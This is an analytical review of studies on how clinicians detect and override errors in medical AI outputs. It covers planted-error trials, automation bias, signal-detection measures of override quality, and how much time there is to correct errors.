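Language models produce whole arguments and letters, which clinicians may find harder to check than a mark on a scan. In a randomized trial run in Pakistan in 2025 and published in NEJM AI in 2026, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half of them received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

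The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that the physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was somewhat larger for the diagnosis each physician thought most likely (90.5% against 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points).

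These scores don't measure how often physicians caught the AI's errors. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. A physician who accepted the AI's wrong diagnosis could therefore still earn points for listing the right one as an alternative.

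The averages also include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect of reading flawed advice was probably larger.

The result is discouraging for hospitals that plan to rely on training, but it does not show that training is useless. As Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have done worse. In the same line of research, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* later tested prompts at the moment of decision with 72 physicians.

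Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a more routine task, replying to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

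Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without edits, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% of all the doctors must have edited the draft but left the error in, perhaps while softening the tone or adding a greeting. A hospital that counted every edit as a sign of careful review would have included these edits.

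The doctors seem to have been largely unaware of how much they had missed. After the exercise, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

### Unsafe drug doses

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest catch rate. The researchers recruited 38 intensive care doctors for a simulated ward in London, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). A screen then showed the AI's recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe. One called for a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.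 The doctors could revise their own doses, and then said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if it were about to be carried out automatically.

In a study by Festor and colleagues, doctors stopped 83% of the AI's unsafe recommendations and 29% of its safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts doctors who did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that the senior doctor would most likely have rejected it. The 92% may overstate how often doctors noticed the error, because they wanted senior help in 40% of cases before seeing any AI recommendation, and some requests probably came from uncertainty about the patient. Unsafe recommendations did prompt some requests, as the rate rose to 57% after an unsafe recommendation but was 36% after a safe one.

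The doctors stopped about 63 unsafe recommendations and 44 safe ones. A doctor who stops many recommendations will catch many errors through caution alone, so researchers use signal detection measures to separate caution from the ability to tell unsafe recommendations from safe ones. Some of the 44 may also have been reasonable disagreements, because nobody knows the best doses for a given patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely even though they had the same information.

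The unsafe advice also affected what the doctors prescribed. Their vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation and 0.01 after a safe one. For comparison, a doctor's first dose typically differed from the group's average by 0.04, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on half of the doctors. The doctors most influenced by the unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for a second opinion, so a doctor can evidently doubt a recommended dose and still move toward it.

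In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had stopped the unsafe recommendation gave in and let it go ahead. Two people are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and on a real ward a colleague could equally argue for the safer option.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

A clinician who misses an AI's error at first might still discover that the system is unreliable when its predictions do not come true. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned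 whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

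The physicians' own treatment decisions made the AI's labels look right, which made the error harder to notice. With those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover but only about 14 of the others. A physician who compared recoveries in the two groups would conclude that the AI had classified them correctly. To find the error, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. Something similar could happen in a hospital that gives fewer treatments to patients when its software predicts they are unlikely to benefit.

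This cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The "highly sensitive" patients and the others therefore had the same recovery rate however the physicians treated them. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 for the two groups, respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

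Vinas and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to real practice. The physicians had no patient histories and no prior knowledge of the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so deferring to the AI's may have been sensible at first. Their effectiveness ratings are harder to defend, because they gave them after seeing all 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes toward AI in general nor how reliable they considered this system significantly affected whom they treated.

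### Where doctors looked

A doctor can miss an AI error by not looking at the evidence or by looking at it and misjudging it. Eye tracking helps to tell these apart, although it measures only where people look.

In the intensive care simulation, 19 of the 38 doctors had usable gaze recordings. On average, they fixed their gaze on the AI screen 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. The screen also offered four kinds of explanation, such as a list of the patient data that had contributed most. The explanations received 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to establish whether that difference was real. The doctors did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin significantly more in unsafe scenarios than in safe ones.

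The doctors seem to have recognized an unsafe dose mainly by comparing it with the one they had just chosen, without investigating how the AI arrived at it. This works well for extreme doses, but would probably work less well for a wrong dose within the range that doctors commonly prescribe. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but these ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at the explanations. A hospital that asks its staff whether explanations help may therefore learn little about whether anyone uses them.

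AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a study by Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists reading mammograms with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI had marked and less on the rest of the breast. They detected cancer more accurately overall, according to RSNA (2025), the radiology society that published the study. But any cancer the AI fails to mark is in the area that radiologists now spend less time examining.

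The experiment with NHS readers fits this account. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI had missed a cancer, readers made fewer fixations and looked for a shorter time. At least part of the problem was therefore that they searched less. A reminder to think critically about AI marks might not help in these cases, because the AI hasn't marked the cancer.

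### Why catch rates differ so much

| Task | Participants | Outputs with planted or known errors | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorizing mammograms | 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 | Right category in 20% to 46% of cases, depending on experience |
| Finding cancers on mammograms | 10 screening readers | 28 of 60 | Found 39% of the cancers that the AI missed (71% without AI) |
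| Managing breast cases described in text | 20 residents | About half | Right decision in 45% (early-stage) or 89% (advanced) |
| Diagnosing written cases | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 in one group | Reasoning score 14 points lower over all six cases |
| Replying to patients | 20 primary care doctors | 4 of 18 | Corrected about a third of the faulty drafts |
| Dosing in sepsis | 38 intensive care doctors | 2 of 6 | Stopped 83% of unsafe doses |

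These experiments differ in many ways at once, so none of the following explanations can account for the gaps on its own.

The most obvious factor in whether doctors notice an error is its size. Festor and colleagues chose extreme doses and acknowledge that this may have inflated the catch rate. A misspelled medicine is much easier to overlook. But a medically serious error can also be hard to notice. Only five of the 20 primary care doctors flagged the reply about the child with ketoacidosis, even though the child had textbook signs. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, which seems reasonable unless the doctor rereads the patient's message and reconsiders the diagnosis.

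Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking may matter more. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial in the review tested this hypothesis. It would explain why the advanced residents did so well with written cases, where everything they needed was on the page. It would also explain why doctors do badly with omissions, because checking for something the AI left out means searching the whole image or record again. Two of the four errors in the message study were omissions.

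Clinicians are probably also more likely to notice an AI error if they make their own judgment first. The intensive care doctors had already chosen a dose, so a very different number stood out. The physicians in the Vinas experiments saw the AI's label before they made any decision, and someone reviewing a draft reply starts from the AI's version. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of chest X-rays, notes that radiologists who see the AI's findings only after their own reading can still do their usual systematic search first. But making an independent judgment first doesn't guarantee that clinicians will catch the AI's errors. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Some changed their category because the AI had pointed out something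 they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than their own first impression.

Expertise helps, but how much depends on the error. It protected readers from false aneurysms and wrong risk estimates. The advanced residents also seemed to know when the AI was wrong, since their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents. But the NHS readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, still missed most of the cancers that the AI had not marked. In the intensive care simulation, senior doctors did not stop significantly more unsafe doses than junior ones. The juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%), but this protects patients only if a senior doctor is available.

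Time pressure probably lowers catch rates, but none of these experiments compared hurried clinicians with unhurried ones. The intensive care doctors had no time limit and averaged 5.4 minutes per patient, and the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case. Many clinicians work much faster. Even in the eye-tracking study, NHS readers took about 25 seconds to read a mammogram without AI prompts.

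Planted errors were also far more common than errors should be in a product that a hospital uses, and finding mistakes often gives people a reason to keep looking. Biro and colleagues suspect that their doctors grew less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, even though more than a fifth contained errors. With one error in 500 drafts, vigilance could be considerably worse. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists may also unconsciously shift their threshold for calling an image suspicious when AI has sorted the images so that their list contains more cancers than usual.

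The last difference, perhaps an underrated one, is what participants expected of the AI. Festor and colleagues told doctors that the AI had done well on past data but had not yet been tested on current patients. For every patient, they then asked whether the doctor would stop the AI. Doctors aren't asked this on an ordinary ward, and being asked makes them more likely to doubt the AI. By contrast, Dratsch and colleagues built up trust by showing participants ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

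Distrust of machines in particular may matter less than expected. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. So part of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary difficulty of rejecting advice when unsure.

### Do simulations misrepresent real care?

These experiments may not show how clinicians behave with real patients, and could make them look worse than they are. A doctor assessing invented cases for a study has little to lose, and may accept an answer that they would have checked if a real patient were at risk. In practice, doctors can also examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague. They also know their field, whereas the physicians in the Vinas experiments faced a disease that does not exist.

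Other features have the opposite effect. Participants know that researchers are watching them, they usually have enough time, and they meet errors every few cases. Festor and colleagues concede that even their elaborate simulation could not reproduce the competing priorities of a real intensive care unit. Their doctors also made only one decision about each patient, while a doctor in a real unit would have to watch the same patient and software for hours.

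Because it is hard to tell which set of distortions is larger, the catch rates should not be used as estimates for hospitals. Sánchez similarly judges that the mammography experiments show that readers are susceptible to wrong AI output, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. The comparisons within each experiment are more trustworthy than the rates. The NHS readers were their own controls and the physicians in Pakistan were randomly assigned to groups, so in both cases the wrong or missing output is the most likely cause of the worse performance. The objection would succeed completely only if this effect disappeared in real care, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

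Evidence from real care suggests that AI support can help radiologists find more cancers overall, even if they find fewer of those the AI misses. In the MASAI trial of Swedish breast screening, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading, and specificity was the same. This is compatible with the NHS experiment's poor results for cancers the AI missed. Suppose an AI tool marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses ten. If radiologists' sensitivity for those ten falls by 32 percentage points, they lose about three cancers, but they still find more overall if the marks help them find at least four more among the other 90.

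MASAI therefore gives a good reason to use AI in screening, but it provides little evidence that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. To measure how often they do, a hospital would have to plant errors in its own workflow or have experts check the cases independently.

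## Telling right overrides from wrong ones

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that clinicians override. On its own, it is almost useless as a measure of safety, though it is probably the easiest figure for a hospital to collect because software can log it without anyone reviewing a case.

Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and clinicians on each ward override 100. On ward A they override 90 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, and on ward B 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones. The override rate is 10% on both. If every override of a wrong recommendation leads to the right care, ward A's clinicians cut the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 20, while ward B's raise it to 180, the same number they would average by overriding 100 recommendations at random.

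### The four cells

The two wards differ in how their decisions fall into four cells:

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician overrides |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Correct acceptance | False override |
| AI wrong | Missed error | Correct override |

Three rates follow from these counts:

- catch rate = correct overrides ÷ all wrong outputs
- false override rate = false overrides ÷ all right outputs
- share of overrides that were right = correct overrides ÷ all overrides

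On ward A these are 90%, about 1% and 90%. On ward B all three are 10%.

The override rate combines the catch rate and the false override rate, weighted by how often the AI is wrong. A manager who watches only the override rate therefore can't tell whether a fall reflects better software or less vigilant clinicians. In ward A, the rate would fall from 10% to about 5.6% if the vendor halved the number of AI errors, and to 5.5% if the AI stayed the same but the clinicians' catch rate halved.

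To fill in the table, someone has to judge whether the outputs were right, including the ones clinicians accepted. A hospital that reviews only its overrides can learn what share of them were right, but not the catch rate, because the errors clinicians missed are all among the outputs they accepted.

The counts also depend on which decision the evaluator scores. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues studied cases where the AI was wrong but the resident put the breast finding in the right category. In 19.4% of them, the resident still followed the AI on what to do next. An evaluator would count these as catches when scoring the category, but as missed errors when scoring the patient's management.

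### Separating judgment from caution

Signal detection theory measures people's ability to spot errors separately from their caution. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI.

The usual version of the theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion, which varies from case to case along a bell curve. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two curves overlap. The clinician overrides when suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

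d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the clinician cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones, as on ward B. The clinician leans toward overriding if c is negative and toward accepting if it is positive.

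In the simulated intensive care unit, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. Since z(83%) is 0.95 and z(29%) is −0.55, d′ is about 1.5 and c is about −0.2. The doctors could tell unsafe recommendations from safe ones reasonably well and leaned slightly toward stopping recommendations. Using the study's 92% figure instead of 83% would inflate d′ to almost 2, because the 92% includes requests for a senior opinion and the 29% does not.

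These values are calculated by assuming that all 38 doctors shared one threshold, that both bell curves have the same width, and that every safe recommendation was right. The first assumption tends to understate the doctors' sensitivity.

With d′ fixed, doctors can only trade one kind of mistake for the other. If the same doctors raised their threshold for overriding until they stopped only 5% of safe recommendations, their catch rate would fall to about 45%. To keep it at 83%, they would need a d′ of about 2.6. Warning doctors to be more skeptical moves the threshold but doesn't raise d′ unless it also leads them to look at better evidence.

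Tests of reviewers should count both the AI errors they miss and the correct outputs they reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and suggests including statements that are surprising but true. Overall accuracy can hide the difference, because two groups can be equally accurate while one misses more errors and the other rejects more correct outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises this problem for comparisons between AI designs, since seeing a recommendation can change how much evidence a person requires.

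Short tests also give poor estimates for individuals. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, evaluators usually add 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the number of outputs before calculating each rate. With this correction, an intensive care doctor who stopped both unsafe recommendations and none of the four safe ones would have a d′ of only about 2.2, despite making no errors.

### When errors are rare

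A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, so 59% of the recommendations the doctors stopped were unsafe. If only 5% had been unsafe and the doctors had stopped the same percentages of unsafe and safe recommendations, then out of 1,000 they would have stopped about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and 276 of the 950 safe ones. Only about 13% of their stops would have been right.

In practice, doctors would probably trust such an AI more and override fewer of its recommendations, both right and wrong, which would raise the share of overrides that were right. But with any AI that is usually right, even clinicians with good judgment can make mostly wrong overrides, because right outputs are much more common than wrong ones.

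### What the clinician would have done alone

The four cells do not record whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A radiologist who agrees with a correct AI finding may have spotted it already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards, and count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ. They define two measures:

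- relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer
- relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer

Relative self-reliance resembles the catch rate but leaves out AI errors that the person would have made anyway. This matters for assigning blame, because an AI that leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis is worse than one that fails to correct a mistaken doctor. But asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's advice changes the task, and having committed to an answer, they may be quicker to dismiss good advice.

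Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculated equivalent figures from ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. Four of the datasets were medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy, and the others included fake videos and news headlines. People took the AI's advice in only 34% of cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong and they had been right.

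Those averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4. This is much lower than in the intensive care simulation, but the two values are not comparable because Berger and colleagues' rates cover only disagreements, which excludes the easy cases where the person and the AI agree. Berger and colleagues also count accepting correct advice as a "hit", which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

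### The break-even condition

Whether overrides help on balance depends on who is right when clinicians override, and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Among the overrides, let *a* be the share in which the AI was right and *k* the share in which the clinician was right. In any remaining cases both were wrong. Let H(AI) be the average harm from following a wrong output and H(clinician) the average harm from a wrong override. Then:

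expected harm from following the AI = (1 − *a*) × H(AI)

expected harm from overriding = (1 − *k*) × H(clinician)

Overriding helps if the mistakes it introduces cause less harm than the mistakes it prevents would have. When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the clinician must be right more often than the AI in the cases where the clinician overrides. Being more accurate than the AI overall is neither necessary nor sufficient. A clinician who is less accurate overall can still improve on the AI by overriding it only where it is weak.

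If exactly one of the two is right each time, the condition becomes:

*k* > H(clinician) ÷ [H(AI) + H(clinician)]

In the example with 5% unsafe recommendations, *k* is 13%, so stopping helps if following an unsafe dose is more than about 6.6 times as harmful as stopping a safe one. That seems plausible for extreme doses, since stopping a safe recommendation often just means going back to the doctor's own dose.

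Overrides can pass this test as a group even though the least convincing ones do more harm than good. In signal detection theory, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the threshold that minimizes expected harm is:

best c = ln[((1 − *e*) ÷ *e*) × (H(clinician) ÷ H(AI))] ÷ d′

If 5% of recommendations were unsafe, the simulated doctors' threshold for stopping would be best only if an unsafe dose did about 26 times as much harm as a needless stop. If the ratio were 10, their stops would still reduce harm overall, but stopping less often would reduce it more.

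### Two tests of the condition

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums. The main choice was between a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs again, this time with the AI's answers shown. The AI alone was right on 95% of the photographs.

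In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these cases and reached a correct diagnosis in 95.9% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were correct in only 33 (31.7%). The published counts imply that the AI was right in 64 to 69 of those 104 cases. If all mistakes were equally harmful, the rejections therefore failed the break-even test by a wide margin.

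By the same calculation, when the clinicians disagreed with the AI, they rejected about 70% of its wrong answers but only 15% of its right ones. The AI was wrong in only about a tenth of the disagreements, however, so false overrides still outnumbered correct ones. Most of the loss in correct diagnoses came from junior residents, who were right in 8 of the 48 cases where they rejected the AI's answer. The three professors did almost as well as the AI in the 26 cases where they rejected its answer, with 11 correct diagnoses to its 13 or 14.

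Several features of the study favored the AI. Its training images came from the same hospital, and Yi and colleagues excluded every image on which their two reference experts disagreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. The clinicians spent a median of three seconds per image, although they had up to a minute. Some apparent rejections of the AI may reflect the clinicians' inconsistency over the three months, since in 33 assessments a clinician abandoned a correct first diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

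Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can turn into cancer. They analyzed 1,034 assessments in which 22 endoscopists watched videos with and without an AI that marked suspicious tissue. If each assessment is a simple yes or no, the counts fill all four cells:

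| | Endoscopist agrees with the AI | Endoscopist overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 715 | 165 |
| AI wrong | 99 | 55 |

The catch rate was 36%, the false override rate was 19%, and a quarter of the overrides were right. The endoscopists were therefore poor at telling when the AI was wrong (d′ of about 0.5) and leaned toward accepting its answer (c of about +0.6). The four experts did no better than the others, with a catch rate of 33% against 37% and the same false override rate. When asked why they had disregarded the AI, endoscopists often said only that it "did not feel right".

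Overriding here would prevent as much harm as it caused if the AI's mistakes were three times as harmful as the endoscopists'. The published counts do not separate missed disease from false alarms, which differ greatly in how much harm they do.

In these experiments, people resisted wrong advice at much the same rate but differed widely in how often they took good advice:

| Experiment | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
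|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, advice without explanations (Schemmer and colleagues) | 30% | 72% |
| Ten datasets (Berger and colleagues) | 34% | 80% |
| Barrett's esophagus (Roser and colleagues) | 36% | 71% |
| Middle ear disease (Yi and colleagues) | About 85% | About 70% |

The ear clinicians may have been so willing to switch because they had made their first diagnoses three months earlier and had no fresh judgment to defend. Many were also trainees who found the task hard.

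### AI alone against clinicians with AI

Researchers in medical informatics have long assumed that a person and a computer together outperform either alone, an idea that *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* calls the field's "fundamental theorem". Recent comparisons mostly show that clinicians do better with AI than without it, but fewer show that clinicians using AI do better than the AI alone.

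*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, in which a language model compared its diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on the differences. The AI alone scored higher than the clinicians who worked with it, but the difference was not significant. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone, though its estimate was too imprecise to exclude a large advantage for either.

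One exception is in written explanations of end-of-life care. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated physician-revised AI drafts above both unrevised AI text and text that physicians wrote alone.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle ear diagnosis | 54% to 79% | 87% to 94% | 95% |
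| Barrett's esophagus | 69% | 74% | 85% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| End-of-life explanations (ratings of 4 or more for medical validity) | 65% | 85% | 53% |

The kind of task may explain the exception. When the answer is one of a few diagnoses, a clinician can improve on the AI only by spotting the cases it gets wrong. A physician revising a letter drafted by AI can improve it by fixing the bad paragraphs and keeping the rest.

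The largest recent physician study in this group had a similar result. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The paper's updated version includes a randomized study from April 2026, in which 101 US physicians wrote management plans with and without AI. They scored higher with access to the language model GPT-5.4, but still lower than many AI systems working alone.

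The physicians often left out appropriate recommendations that the AI had given them. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or the AI's responses to them, so the physicians evidently contributed something the AI lacked. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, though. Language models drafted the list of possible actions that experts then rated, and the automated grader often marked a step as missing when the physician had implied it but not written it down.

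### Should clinicians override less?

These results make a fair case for fewer overrides. If the endoscopists in the Barrett's study had accepted every AI answer, 85% of their assessments would have been right instead of 74%. Roser and colleagues estimate a larger gain from "blind trust", around 16% of cases, but that figure leaves out the 55 AI errors the endoscopists avoided. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports critics' argument that a human reviewer adds noise when the AI is consistently better at the task.

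According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a group led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School found that 227 radiologists did not become more accurate on average with AI assistance, because they gave its outputs too little weight. Rajpurkar suggests that the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and that clinicians read the rest, using AI help only when they are unsure.

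Doctors may also mistake an improvement for an error. Festor and colleagues describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which an AI that is better than current practice sometimes recommends something no doctor would have done. Unless the AI can explain why, a careful doctor has good reason to override the recommendation.

The main objection to using average accuracy is that it counts a trivial mistake the same as a fatal one. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system, and argue that safety depends on the frequency, severity and type of a system's errors. Their scoring gives a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one. They chose this ratio because it kept the ranking of systems stable, so it doesn't measure patients' preferences, but it can serve as an illustration.

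Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, with 5 severe errors and 45 mild ones. Clinicians catch 4 of the severe errors and 10 of the mild ones, but their false overrides add 60 mild errors. Accuracy drops from 95% to about 90%, which would favor removing the clinicians if accuracy were the only measure. But if a severe error counts as much as 24 mild ones, the overrides reduce weighted harm from 165 to 119.

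The reply works only if clinicians are especially good at catching severe errors. They were good at catching extreme drug doses, but most primary care doctors missed the error in a draft response that overlooked a child's diabetic emergency. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, and encouraging clinicians to override more often would do little about those.

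Berger and colleagues found that a more accurate arrangement can catch fewer of the AI's errors. They simulated having a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person who had not seen the AI's answer settling any disagreement. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people AI advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. Whether the overall gain justifies missing more of the AI's errors depends on how serious those errors are, and the study scored all errors equally.

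Small comparisons also often miss rare errors. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake in one out of 200 cases, a random set of 100 images has about a 61% chance of not including one. The ear study used 100 images, all from the hospital where the AI was trained, so its 95% accuracy figure is weak evidence for telling doctors at another hospital to stop overriding the AI.

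## Acting in time and returning the patient to safe care

A clinician can recognize that an AI output is wrong and still fail to protect the patient, because the correction comes too late or the care that follows is unsafe. Catch rates usually don't measure either problem, since most experiments end when the clinician decides.

### Fitting the delay inside the window

The intervention window opens when the AI error occurs, and five delays use it up:

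total delay = time for the error to become visible + time to notice it + time to judge it + time to act + time for the action to take effect

The correction prevents the harm only if the total delay is shorter than the window.

Suppose an insulin pump wrongly detects a meal at 2:00 a.m. and gives a sleeping patient a large dose that will cause a seizure at 3:30 unless someone intervenes. The falling glucose level sets off an alarm after 30 minutes, and the alarm wakes the patient 10 minutes later. The patient needs 5 minutes to understand the problem and 5 to find some juice, and the sugar takes 15 minutes to work. The total delay is 65 minutes, which is less than the 90 minutes available, so the correction succeeds. If the patient sleeps through the alarm for another 30 minutes, the same response takes effect 5 minutes too late to prevent the seizure.

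Whether an override prevents harm also depends on the action chosen. In this example, suspending the pump takes seconds but would probably not prevent the seizure, because the insulin already in the body keeps working. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) found a similar limit in simulations of automated insulin delivery. Safety monitors could return more patients to a safe glucose level if they warned early enough, but relying on an insulin pump alone limited how many recovered.

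Where staff check at fixed intervals, much of the delay may be waiting for the next check. Suppose a nurse checks a device every four hours and an error causes harm after one hour. If errors are equally likely at any time, a check falls inside the window about a quarter of the time. The later steps reduce this further:

chance of correcting the error in time = (window − time needed after the check) ÷ interval between checks

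If judging the error, acting and waiting for the effect together take 30 minutes, the nurse has to check within the first half hour, and the chance of being in time drops to 12.5%. Hourly checks would raise it to 50%. Even a nurse who recognized every error on sight would need to check every 30 minutes to be in time for all of them.

The timing of the errors can make this better or worse. If the software calculates new doses just after each nursing round, almost every error goes unreviewed for close to four hours, and the nurse corrects none in time. Calculating the doses just before the round would solve most of the problem at no cost.

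### How long the steps take

Designers sometimes accept a delay at the first step to reduce false alarms. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital's version of the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), the sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins. Following feedback from clinicians, this version sent no alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction.

Staff may notice an alert within seconds or not at all. *Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark for robots that takes some of its time limits from hospital studies, cites a median of 55 seconds for nurses outside the room to reach a critical alarm. It also reports that nurses answered only 26% of the alarms within 90 seconds, so the median probably leaves out many alarms that got a slow response or none. For sepsis alerts, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major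 health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Some patients whose alerts were not acknowledged may still have received prompt treatment, since doctors can treat a patient without clicking on the alert.

Clinicians responded much better to TREWS. Across five hospitals it generated 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of them within one hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. These times include both noticing the alert and judging it. If clinicians had only had one hour to act, they would have judged only about half of the alerts in time, and would still have needed time to order and give any treatment.

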